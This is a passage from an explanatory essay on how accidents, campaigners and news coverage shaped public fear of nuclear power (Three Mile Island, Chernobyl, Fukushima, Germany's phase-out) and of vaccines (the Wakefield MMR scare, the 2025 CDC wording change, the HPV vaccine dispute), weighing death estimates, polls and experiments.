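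### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve then stuck open, draining cooling water from the reactor, and confusing instruments led the operators to cut the emergency supply. About half the reactor's core melted. The thick containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and what escaped was mainly xenon and krypton, gases that the body hardly retains. The average dose to the two million people nearby was about 0.01 millisieverts (mSv), less than a hundredth of what they received from natural sources in a year. Most later studies found no cancers attributable to the release, although a few researchers dispute this.

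Officials caused much of the confusion. A spokesman for the operating company said there was no risk of a meltdown, but the NRC soon said there was. On 30 March officials mistook a radiation reading taken directly above the plant for one taken outside it, and Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left. NRC staff then warned, also mistakenly, that hydrogen in the reactor might explode. A presidential commission concluded that the accident's main effect on health was mental stress.

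Some writers on AI have studied the Three Mile Island accident as a guide to how the public might react to an AI accident. It is also a fairly clean test of whether campaigners or events changed public opinion. Activists had campaigned for years, yet in 1976 Californians rejected a measure to restrict nuclear power by two to one. Just before the accident, about 60% of Americans favoured building more plants and 30% opposed it. Immediately afterwards, about 45% were on each side. Support recovered briefly and then fell again, around the time the commission's report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage.

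The accident was therefore the more likely cause of the sudden shift. But people already had a story to fit the accident into, partly from campaigners and partly from *The China Syndrome*, which had opened twelve days earlier and was about a near-meltdown and a cover-up. The AEC's record also made it easier to believe that officials were lying when they were often just confused.

It is less clear that fear stopped the building of American reactors. Utilities ordered about 40 in 1973 but only a handful a year from 1975, well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, interest rates were high and construction costs kept rising. Stricter safety rules, which campaigners had pressed for, explain some of the rise in costs, so protest may have had an indirect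 effect.

### Chernobyl

The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On 26 April 1986 operators were running a safety test at low power when the reactor, which had a serious design flaw, surged out of control and exploded. Unlike the reactor in Pennsylvania, it had no containment building. A fire burned for about ten days, and radioactive iodine and caesium spread over much of Europe. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* reports 31 early deaths, all among plant staff and emergency workers.

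Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. They evacuated the nearest town after a day and a half but did too little to stop children elsewhere from drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. By 2005 more than 6,000 people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident had developed thyroid cancer, and 15 had died of it. The iodine probably caused a large share of these cancers, and prompt warnings would have prevented many of them.

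Western governments gave conflicting advice. French officials said that the fallout required no precautions, while West German states set a confusing mix of limits on milk and vegetables. Opinion did not shift most in the European countries that received the most fallout, which suggests that politics and news coverage mattered more than the amount of fallout. West Germany's Social Democrats resolved that August to abandon nuclear power within ten years. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990.

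### How many people Chernobyl will kill

In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, which brought together UN agencies and the governments of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, projected that radiation from the accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 people. Greenpeace responded in 2006 with an estimate of 93,000 cancer deaths. Two other 2006 estimates, by the World Health Organization (WHO) and by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, fall between these figures.

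| Estimate | Projected deaths | People included |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | Up to 4,000 | About 600,000 of the most exposed: emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas |
| WHO | Up to 9,000 | The same people, plus several million in other contaminated parts of the three countries |
| Cardis and colleagues | About 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) | All of Europe, up to 2065 |
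| Greenpeace | 93,000 | A much wider population, with cancer statistics from Belarus as the basis |

Estimates of a nuclear accident's death toll depend heavily on whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer. Most use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in direct proportion to dose, with no safe level. The main evidence comes from Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, many of whom received large doses in an instant. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency cites a standard estimate that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts, or mSv) adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. If 100,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the model predicts 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 50 deaths. If 500 million people each receive 0.2 mSv, it predicts 5,000 deaths.

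Nobody could confirm those 5,000 deaths by counting, because around 100 million of the same people would die of cancer anyway. If doses that small are harmless, the true number is zero. The Forum, the WHO and Cardis all used roughly this model, and their totals differ mainly because each included more people with low doses than the one before.

The assumption is reasonable but unproven. A 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers, led by the epidemiologist David Richardson, found that cancer deaths rose roughly in proportion to dose, even at fairly low doses. Most Europeans received much less radiation from Chernobyl than many of these workers did over their careers, so the study does not settle whether the assumption holds for them. The UN's scientific committee on radiation refuses to project deaths from such small doses because the estimates would be too uncertain.

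Greenpeace's estimate also relies on the less well-supported assumption that radiation caused much of the rise in recorded cancers in Belarus, though better screening and reporting also raise such figures. Greenpeace also suggested that the accident had already caused about 200,000 deaths of all kinds in the three countries, partly by comparing death rates in contaminated and cleaner regions. But death rates there rose sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, for reasons that included alcohol and poverty.

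Greenpeace's numbers are therefore probably much too high, but it was partly right to complain that the Forum had played down the accident. The Forum's press release presented 4,000 as the total, while its technical work projected several thousand more deaths among people with lower doses. A well-calibrated estimate would have been between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of deaths, most of which doctors could never trace to the accident.

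### Pregnancies ended in Greece

The fear also did harm. In Greece the typical dose from Chernobyl was below 1 mSv, far too little to justify ending a pregnancy. But rumours and contradictory reports spread in May 1986, and some obstetricians advised abortion or agreed to it. *The victims of chernobyl in Greece* (Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues, 1987) found that births the following January were well below what earlier years would predict, and estimated from the shortfall that 23% of women in early pregnancy had abortions because of the accident. *Psychological Effects* (2013), from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, still cites this figure in discussing the dangers of excessive concern about radiation.

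The method is indirect, but abortion records would be harder to interpret because Greece liberalised its abortion law in 1986, so recorded abortions could have risen that year even without the accident. Couples postponing pregnancy can explain only a little of the fall in births, since most babies due in January 1987 were conceived before the panic.

Evidence from other countries is weaker. In Denmark, abortions increased slightly, and *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) concludes that anxiety and public debate caused more fetal deaths there than radiation did. For Italy, *Increase in Induced Abortions in Europe*, published by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, gives an estimate of 28 to 52 unnecessary abortions a day for five months, or roughly 4,000 to 8,000 in all. But *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* (1990) reports that births fell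 by 7.2% in February 1987 but rose again in the spring, and that the half-year total was almost exactly as expected. Many Italian couples seem to have delayed pregnancy rather than had abortions. The ministry lists no extra abortions for Sweden, Norway or Hungary.

These results cast doubt on the most widely repeated figure for abortions prompted by fear of Chernobyl, and suggest that people who warn about the harm done by exaggerated fear can exaggerate too. Vice's *Why hundreds of thousands of women ended their pregnancies after Chernobyl* quotes a 1987 journal article that put the number of wanted pregnancies aborted in western Europe at 100,000 to 200,000. Official abortion figures rose significantly in 1986 in only two of 15 affected European countries, Greece and Slovakia, and both had changed their abortion laws that year.

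### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a huge earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that killed about 18,000 people and flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The reactors lost the electricity they needed for cooling, and three of them melted down. They released roughly a tenth as much radioactive iodine as Chernobyl and a fifth as much caesium, much of which blew out to sea. Nobody died of radiation sickness. In 2018 the government accepted, for the purposes of compensation, that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer, but this was not a scientific finding.

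Some opponents of nuclear power predicted that the 2011 Fukushima accident would cause large numbers of cancers. The chemist Christopher Busby projected more than 400,000 extra cases within 200 kilometres of the plant over fifty years. In 2021 the UN's scientific committee on radiation concluded that any increase in cancer among the public would probably be too small to detect.

Critics of the Japanese authorities had stronger evidence. The plant's owner, TEPCO, avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use it. In 2008 its engineers had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the site, but the company had not built defences against one. Officials failed to publish forecasts of where the fallout would go, and some families fled into its path. A parliamentary inquiry in 2012 called the accident man-made and blamed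 collusion between the industry, its regulators and the government.

The evacuation killed more people than the radiation did. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and about 60 hospital and nursing-home patients died within three weeks, some after long bus journeys without proper care. Others died later from the effects of stress, interrupted treatment and life in temporary housing. The newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* interviewed local authorities and counted 1,232 deaths linked to the nuclear evacuation by March 2015. It would be unfair to blame all of these deaths on irrational fear, since officials ordered the evacuation without knowing how much more radiation would escape. But they could have sheltered frail patients until safe transport arrived, and let people return sooner to places with low doses.

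### What it cost to stop the reactors

Within 14 months of the accident, Japan had shut down all its reactors, and utilities burned more imported coal, gas and oil instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) examines whether the resulting rise in electricity prices caused deaths. By the end of 2014, prices had risen by 38% in the Tokyo region but only by about 15% in regions that had used little or no nuclear power. Regulators set these prices according to the companies' costs, so the economists could treat the regional differences as close to an experiment.

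The economists used monthly records from Japan's 21 largest cities for 2007 to 2014. When prices rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity, with a delay of one or two months. They cut back more in winter, when most Japanese homes rely on electricity for heating. The economists also found that temperatures below freezing killed more people when electricity was expensive. They found no such effect between 0°C and 4°C or in hot weather.

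The higher prices were associated with about 320 deaths a year in these cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population. Assuming that people elsewhere had similar weather and habits, Neidell and colleagues estimated more than 4,500 deaths nationally. They compared this with the 1,232 evacuation deaths and a projected 130 deaths from radiation, and concluded that stopping the reactors had contributed to more deaths than the accident. That conclusion depends on the national estimate, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the accident's combined total of 1,362.

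The main conclusion in the working paper's abstract was that these deaths outnumber those from the accident. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), the published version, drops that claim from its abstract but keeps the finding about cold weather. The narrower claim is easier to defend. Oil was unusually expensive in 2012 for reasons unrelated to Fukushima, so the shutdown may not explain the whole increase in prices.

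People used less electricity both because of prices and because the government urged them to save it. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that areas with stricter saving targets had more deaths, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany reacted more strongly to Fukushima than most countries nearer to Japan. Protesters had opposed nuclear sites there since the 1970s, and the Green party grew partly out of that movement. A coalition that included the Greens negotiated a gradual phase-out around 2000. Angela Merkel's government postponed it in 2010, then reversed that decision within days of the accident, as about 250,000 people joined protests. Eight of Germany's 17 reactors closed in 2011. France, which had no comparably strong anti-nuclear party, kept its reactors running. Decades of campaigning help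 explain why the accident had such a large effect in Germany.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha) estimates that this decision cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each German power plant would have produced if the country had kept its reactors, and compared this with actual output. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even though renewable energy was growing quickly. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that the effect lasted until the data ended in 2019.

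These figures are lower than the ones that first made news. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's 2020 working paper, covering the years to 2017, estimated $12 billion a year. The Washington Examiner's headline, *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, came from an early version. Other totals vary even more. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, puts the avoidable deaths at 5,800, while WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, puts them at 24,000 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*. As with Chernobyl, these are statistical deaths, so nobody can identify the individual victims, and the total depends on assumptions about harm from low exposures. But the evidence that ordinary air pollution kills people is much stronger than the evidence that very small doses of radiation do.

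Closing reactors may have been reasonable despite the low death toll so far, because the worst accident may not have happened yet. In March 2011 the head of Japan's atomic energy commission described to the prime minister a worst case in which people up to 250 kilometres from the Fukushima plant, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave. The government kept this secret until the following year. Nuclear accidents are a tail risk, an unlikely but very severe outcome, and a few decades of experience provide little evidence about outcomes that rare.

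As a rough calculation, suppose a severe accident in Germany would cost €500 billion, about three times the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. On Jarvis and colleagues' figures, the closures would then be worthwhile only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had such an accident at least once every 60 to 170 years. Reactors worldwide have had two accidents with very large radioactive releases, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 1,000 years, and the phase-out would not be worthwhile. But two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and someone who thought an accident near a large city would cost €5 trillion could reasonably disagree.

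### Support recovered, but most closed plants did not reopen

American support for nuclear power has grown since 2020, by 16 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). Gallup has found similar growth with different questions.

| Position | Earlier survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
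| Favour more nuclear plants (Pew Research Center) | 43% in 2020 | 59% in 2025 |
| Favour using nuclear energy (Gallup) | 55% in 2023 | 61% in 2025 |
| Want more emphasis on nuclear power (Gallup) | 39% in 2021 | 46% in 2026 |
| Favour a nuclear plant in their area (Gallup) | 40% in 2007 | 45% in 2026 |

The longer record looks less like a steady recovery from fear. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* gives figures going back to 1994, when 57% favoured nuclear energy. Support reached 62% in 2010 and stayed ahead of opposition until 2015, so Fukushima did not turn Americans against it. A majority opposed it only in 2016, which Gallup links to cheap gas. Support then rose in years of high inflation. Opinion seems to depend on how much people think they need the electricity as well as on how dangerous they think reactors are.

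The reasons people give in Pew Research Center surveys fit this explanation. Among those who want more nuclear plants, 40% mention clean or low-carbon energy and only 13% mention safety. Among opponents, safety is still the most common reason, at 44%. Some supporters may not have changed their minds about how dangerous reactors are, but now think the benefits are worth the risk. These surveys don't show how far beliefs about the danger have become more accurate.

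Willingness to live near a reactor has changed less. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53% opposed a nuclear plant in their area, including 67% of women and 38% of men. In the full results (Gallup, 2026), opposition was 63% in 2001 and 55% in 2006, so the latest figure is within the margin of error of the 2006 one. Local opposition doesn't always come from fear of radiation, since people object to many kinds of large building project near their homes, but the effect on a company that needs a site is much the same.

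Public support for nuclear power has recovered faster than the number of reactors. The United States had 111 reactors in 1990 and 94 in 2025, and Pew Research Center counts eight closures and only three openings in the previous decade. Cheap gas contributed more than fear to many of those closures. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and its owner now plans to restart it to supply power for data centres.

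In Japan and Germany, the Fukushima accident led directly to the shutdowns. In 2023, an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found that a majority of Japanese favoured restarting reactors, for the first time since the accident, but only 14 of the 54 reactors that existed before it had restarted by the end of 2025. In Germany, 81% supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made gas scarce and expensive, and in April 2023 a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought it was wrong to give up nuclear power at that point. The last three German reactors closed that month, and their owners have since begun to dismantle them.

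## Vaccines: the MMR scare and the politics of the HPV vaccine

Fear of nuclear power grew around real accidents, but the belief that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) causes autism spread from a fraudulent medical paper about twelve children. The belief persists more than 16 years after the paper's retraction.

Britain introduced the MMR vaccine in October 1988. By the early 1990s more than 90% of two-year-olds had received it and measles had become rare, according to *Parents' champions vs. vested interests*, a study of whom British parents believed about MMR.

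### Twelve children

On 26 February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, used a press conference to present a paper that *The Lancet* published that week. It described twelve children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, in most cases autism. For eight of them, parents or doctors had linked the first symptoms to the MMR vaccine. Wakefield and his co-authors suggested that the vaccine might inflame the gut and so let harmful proteins reach the brain.

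The paper stated that it had not proved a link. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of a later autism scare, notes that Wakefield was much less guarded at the press conference. He said that children should have three separate vaccines instead of MMR. Journalists reported this advice widely, and few parents would have read the paper's caveats.

Even if every detail had been accurate, the study could not have shown that MMR causes autism. *Vaccine Safety* notes that the study made no proper comparison with unvaccinated children, and that signs of autism tend to appear at about the age when children receive MMR. When nearly every toddler gets the vaccine, some parents will notice the first signs soon after the shot by coincidence.

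Many of the details were also false, and Wakefield had hidden a financial interest. A lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's manufacturers was paying him, eventually more than £400,000. Wakefield had also applied for a patent on a measles vaccine that could have competed with MMR. The journalist Brian Deer began to expose Wakefield's conduct in the *Sunday Times* in February 2004. Within weeks, ten of Wakefield's twelve co-authors had withdrawn the paper's interpretation and said the data were insufficient to show a causal link, as *Vaccine Myth-Buster* recounts. Deer later compared the paper with the children's medical records. Three of the twelve children had never been diagnosed with autism, according to *The contribution of environmental exposure to the etiology of autism spectrum disorder*.

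In 2010 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and struck him off. *The Lancet* retracted the paper that February, twelve years after publishing it. By contrast, the journal that published Séralini's rat study retracted it within 14 months.

### Parents' groups and even-handed news

Some people were suspicious of MMR before the paper was published. In 1994 parents who believed vaccines had injured their children founded a group called JABS, which put families in touch with lawyers. Some of the twelve children reached Wakefield through campaigners. The evidence was therefore partly circular, because some of the parents already blamed the vaccine and the paper presented their opinion as a clinical observation.

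A local newspaper campaign in Wales offers a rare chance to separate a campaign's effect from that of the national news. In July 1997, seven months before the *Lancet* paper, the *South Wales Evening Post* began publishing stories about parents who blamed MMR for their children's illnesses. Two public health doctors, Brendan Mason and Peter Donnelly, later found that MMR uptake had fallen by about 14% in the newspaper's circulation area, compared with about 2% in the rest of Wales. Swansea may have differed from the rest of Wales in other ways, but such a large difference is hard to explain without the newspaper. In 2012 and 2013 the Swansea area had a measles outbreak with more than 1,000 cases.

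Some national newspapers also took Wakefield's side. Many other reporters tried to be fair by giving a worried parent and a government doctor equal space. Coverage peaked around early 2002, after the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had received the vaccine. In a Cardiff University survey that year, 53% of the public thought the evidence was equally strong on both sides, and only 23% knew that most of it favoured the vaccine. News stories can therefore mislead people about the evidence without containing a false statement. Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke later found the same effect in an experiment, in which people who read an article that balanced the two positions were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism than people who read only the scientific consensus.

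The government promptly reassured parents, but it had admitted just two years earlier that it had been wrong about the safety of beef. The health service also refused to offer separate vaccines, for the sound reason that children would have waited longer for full protection. This left anxious parents to choose between the combined vaccine they feared, separate vaccines at a private clinic, and no vaccine.

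### The fall and recovery of British uptake

Official statistics for England give the share of children who had received MMR by their second birthday. The years run from April to March.

| Period | MMR uptake in each successive year |
|---|---|
| 1996–97 to 1999–2000 | 92%, 91%, 88%, 88% |
| 2000–01 to 2003–04 | 87%, 84%, 82%, 80% |
| 2004–05 to 2007–08 | 81%, 84%, 85%, 85% |
| 2008–09 to 2011–12 | 85%, 88%, 89%, 91% |

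The figures for Britain as a whole are similar. *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom* reports that uptake fell to a low of about 81% in 2003–04 and returned to 90% in 2011. In some districts, it was as low as 58%.

Two-thirds of the fall in MMR uptake in England came after 1999–2000, as news coverage was building towards its peak. If the paper alone had frightened parents, most of the fall should have come sooner. The retraction came too late to explain the recovery, because uptake had already climbed from 80% to about 88% when *The Lancet* withdrew the paper.

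Uptake is only a rough guide to belief, because parents may miss an appointment or vaccinate despite their doubts. But the health department began surveying mothers in 1996, before the scare. The share of parents who thought MMR was riskier than the diseases it prevents fell from 24% in 2002 to 14% in 2006. Most British parents never held the mistaken belief, and many of those who did seem to have dropped it within a few years.

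Children who missed the vaccine remained at risk for years. *MMR Vaccine Attitude and Uptake Research in the United Kingdom* attributes the 2012–13 outbreaks in Merseyside and South Wales directly to low uptake among children born between about 1998 and 2004. Uptake in England has since fallen again, to just under 90%, but paediatricians blame much of this on difficulty getting appointments.

### The Danish cohort

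The best evidence against a link comes from Denmark, where national registers record every child's vaccinations and diagnoses. In 2019 the epidemiologist Anders Hviid and three colleagues published a study of 657,461 children born there between 1999 and 2010. They followed the children from their first birthday until 2013, and doctors diagnosed autism in 6,517 of them. About 95% of the children had received MMR.

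Vaccinated children received autism diagnoses at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.02, so the data are consistent with anything from a 15% lower rate to a 2% higher one, including no difference. About 1% of the children had autism, so a 2% increase would mean only one extra case per 5,000 children.

The study was not randomised, so parents who already had an autistic child might have been more likely to refuse MMR, which could have hidden a real risk. Hviid and colleagues therefore looked separately at children with autistic siblings and at children with other risk factors. They found no increase in autism after MMR in either group, and no cluster of diagnoses in the months after vaccination. These results don't rule out that MMR causes autism in too few children for any study to detect, but that is a much smaller claim than the one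 that frightened British parents.

### Measuring the effect of the scare

Nobody ran regular American polls on MMR before 1998, so Motta and Stecula (2021), in *Quantifying the effect of Wakefield et al. (1998) on skepticism about MMR*, measured concern using reports to the US government's register of suspected vaccine injuries. A report shows only that somebody suspected the vaccine had caused an illness, not that it had. They analysed 74,850 reports about MMR from 1990 to 2019 and looked for a sudden change when Wakefield's paper appeared.

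Reports about MMR rose immediately by about 70 a month (plausible range 52 to 89), a large increase given that there had been fewer than 2,000 a year before Wakefield's paper. By 2004 there were more than 4,000 a year. Motta and Stecula found no comparable jump for the vaccine against *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, another childhood infection, which Wakefield had not mentioned. If parents had become more suspicious of all vaccines, or reporting had become easier, reports about both vaccines should have jumped.

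The method leaves some doubt about who became worried. Doctors and other vaccine providers file many of the reports, so some may have started watching for side effects they used to ignore. Lawyers can also submit reports, and thousands of American families sought compensation for autism in the early 2000s, which may have added to the later rise. Motta and Stecula also examined 674 news stories and found more negative coverage after the paper, but that result was weaker.

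Most American parents kept vaccinating their children. An earlier study that Motta and Stecula cite found only a small, short-lived effect on MMR refusals. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, pointed out that national MMR coverage had stayed at or above 90% for over a decade and that fewer than 1% of children received no vaccines. He criticised journalists and health advocates who lamented a collapse in vaccination that had not happened. People are more willing to contribute to a shared good, such as community immunity, if they think others are contributing, so false reports of mass refusal could lead more parents to refuse.

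In Britain, better-educated parents reacted to the MMR scare faster than others. Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2011), in *Anatomy of a health scare*, compared different families' vaccination decisions as the controversy developed. Before the scare, better-educated parents were more likely to give their children MMR. Their uptake then fell faster, until they were less likely than other parents to do so, according to the economists' 2008 working paper. They suggest that educated people absorb new health information sooner. This usually benefits their children, but in this case the information was wrong.

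Educated parents also cut back on other childhood vaccines that nobody had linked to autism. Why Study Economics' *The MMR Controversy* (2008), a summary of the research, suggests that they may have believed too many vaccines could overload a baby's immune system, an idea that Wakefield and some colleagues voiced at the time. In American surveys on GM food, by contrast, the strongest opponents knew less science. A campaign to improve general education would have done little for parents who already followed the news closely.

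### Correcting the belief

If parents refuse a vaccine because of a false belief, correcting the belief should make them more willing to accept it. Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2011 with 1,759 American parents (*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, 2014). They measured the parents' attitudes to vaccines. About twelve days later, they randomly assigned each parent to read one of four messages promoting MMR or, as a control, a text about feeding birds.

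One message used wording from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, to explain that MMR does not cause autism. Another described the symptoms of measles, mumps and rubella, a third told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles, and a fourth showed pictures of sick children. The parents then said how likely they would be to give MMR to a future child.

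None of the messages increased parents' intention to vaccinate. The CDC text reduced the belief that vaccines cause autism, but among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, it also lowered the predicted share who would be very likely to vaccinate from 70% to 45%. Nyhan and colleagues suspect that these parents defended their attitude by thinking of other objections.

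The frightening messages did no better. Among the same parents, the predicted share who thought serious side effects were very likely was 7.7% in the control group and 13.8% after the story of the sick baby. The pictures slightly increased the belief that vaccines cause autism, although that result was of borderline statistical significance.

The study measured what parents said about a hypothetical child, and most of the parents with unfavourable attitudes still planned to vaccinate. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because it comes from comparing small groups. The correction clearly affected parents with the most and least favourable attitudes differently, but the confidence interval for the size of that difference is very wide.

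Later experiments gave mixed results. In 2015 Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar pattern for the flu vaccine. A correction reduced a false belief, but it also reduced the intention to vaccinate among people worried about side effects. Kathryn Haglin repeated that experiment two years later and found no such drop. In another 2015 study, Zachary Horne and colleagues found that attitudes to vaccines improved after people saw a mother's story, pictures and warnings about measles, much like the messages that had failed in 2011. *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* describes an attempt to make people less defensive by having them reflect on their own values before reading Nyhan's text. The exercise did not make parents with negative attitudes more willing to vaccinate, and may have made them less willing.

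By 2021 Nyhan had concluded that corrections rarely make false beliefs stronger. In the 2011 experiment, the correction reduced belief in the autism link. The more reliable lesson is that parents can have several reasons for refusing a vaccine, so removing one may not change their decision.

### The CDC changes its position

For years the CDC told parents on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. On 19 November 2025 the agency changed the page to say that this claim was not evidence-based, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and previously a leading campaigner against vaccines, said he had ordered the change.

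No study can rule out every possible effect, however small, so the same sentence would be true of almost anything given to babies. It also leaves out how large an effect the evidence still allows. For MMR, which American children first receive at 12 to 15 months, the Danish study puts a very low upper limit on any effect. Researchers have studied some vaccines given earlier in infancy less thoroughly, but a 2025 Danish study of 1.2 million children found no increase in autism among those who had received more aluminium, an ingredient of several infant vaccines.

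The new wording seems to influence people who read it. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, published in *Science* in April 2026, reports an experiment in which some American adults read the old statement, others read the new one, and a third group read neither. The experiment had 2,989 participants, according to *Words matter*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) reports that those who read the new statement thought side effects more likely and were less willing to be vaccinated than those who read the old one. The effect did not depend on their politics. It may be smaller outside an experiment, since few parents read the CDC's website and many also hear their own doctor's advice.

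The web page was one of several changes. Kennedy had replaced all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee in June 2025, and early in 2026 the agency reduced its recommendations for flu, COVID-19 and some other childhood vaccines. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered a further reduction on 10 August 2026. The order does not mention autism directly, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in diagnoses. By then, Kennedy's research programme had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link.

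Polls suggest that many Americans are unsure whether vaccines cause autism. In 2024 Gallup found that 13% thought they do, up from 6% in 2015, while about half said they did not know. Motta and Stecula cite a survey published in 2020 in which the share who thought so was higher, about one in three. Results vary partly because some polls make it easier to answer "unsure".

Vaccination has also become more partisan. In 2019, according to Gallup, 52% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats called it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. By 2024 the figures were 26% and 63%. Nautilus describes a 2026 Johns Hopkins University survey, funded by the vaccine manufacturer Merck, in which people who used far-right news outlets were more than twice as likely to have doubts about MMR. People who relied on their doctors had the fewest doubts. The survey can't show whether the outlets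 caused the doubts or attracted people who already had them.

### The return of measles

The United States eliminated measles in 2000, meaning that the virus no longer spread continuously within the country. After that, the country usually had fewer than 200 cases a year. On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew measles elimination status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that a single strain had circulated in each country for at least 12 months.

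By then, the United States had confirmed more than 5,400 measles cases in 2026, the most since 1991 and already double the total for 2025. Ten people had died, at least five of them children. *Measles is no longer considered eliminated in the US and Mexico* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) reports these figures. It adds that nearly all the patients of the past two years were unvaccinated or did not report their vaccination status, and that more than a tenth needed hospital treatment.

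Kennedy and other officials reply, correctly, that vaccination rates were falling before Trump returned to office and that other countries have outbreaks too. MMR coverage among American children starting school fell from about 95% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, below the roughly 95% needed to prevent outbreaks. The present wave began in close-knit Mennonite communities, and the large Texas outbreak was over before the CDC changed its web page. Canada, whose government continued to promote the vaccine, lost its elimination status a year before the United States.

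But Kennedy was campaigning against vaccines during much of that decline, so campaigners may still bear some responsibility for it. The timing of the decline also does not show that officials have done enough since. Kennedy and the CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, have both said that vaccination is the best way to stop measles, and the agency has given states and local health departments $100 million to respond. But Noel Brewer, a public health professor who chaired a committee that analysed the American outbreaks, told Stobbe and Shastri that vaccination programmes falter when leaders do not support them loudly and often.

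### How the HPV vaccine became partisan

American parents had already divided over the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), without anything like the Wakefield paper. HPV is the main cause of cervical cancer, which kills several thousand American women a year. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Merck's vaccine, Gardasil, and the CDC recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12, before most would be exposed to the virus. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it for school, and all but one rejected the idea in the years that followed.

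According to the Cultural Cognition Project, parents' dislike of discussing sex in connection with 11-year-olds only partly explains the opposition to the HPV vaccine. Hepatitis B is also sexually transmitted, yet states added its vaccine to their school requirements in the 1990s with little controversy. More than 90% of young teenagers had received that vaccine when legislatures were fighting over HPV.

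Kahan and Landrum trace the difference to Merck's choices. The company asked for fast-track approval, which the FDA reserves for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified, so the first approval covered only women and girls, and newspapers began writing about a "promiscuity" vaccine before it went on sale. A normal review would probably have led to approval for both sexes within three years.

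Merck then paid for a national campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine. The company worked through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives associated with sex education and abortion rights. In 2007 Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered schools to require the vaccine. After journalists reported Merck's donations to Perry, the legislature overturned the order before it took effect. Journalists soon also uncovered Merck's role in the national campaign, and the company abandoned the campaign.

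State health boards usually decide which vaccines schools require, and attract little attention from political groups. The hepatitis B vaccine went through these boards, so most parents first heard of it from a paediatrician, whereas many first heard of Gardasil from news about a political fight. Some religious groups had promised not to oppose Gardasil if states did not make it compulsory. Merck, its maker, had a commercial reason to hurry, since a rival vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline was awaiting approval.

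### Kahan's experiments

Kahan and four colleagues had begun testing this explanation during the dispute. They asked more than 1,500 American adults about their values and then about the risks and benefits of the HPV vaccine. People who favoured traditional gender roles and individual choice tended to see more risk than people who favoured equality and collective action. When the researchers gave participants balanced, accurate arguments for and against the vaccine, the two groups disagreed more.

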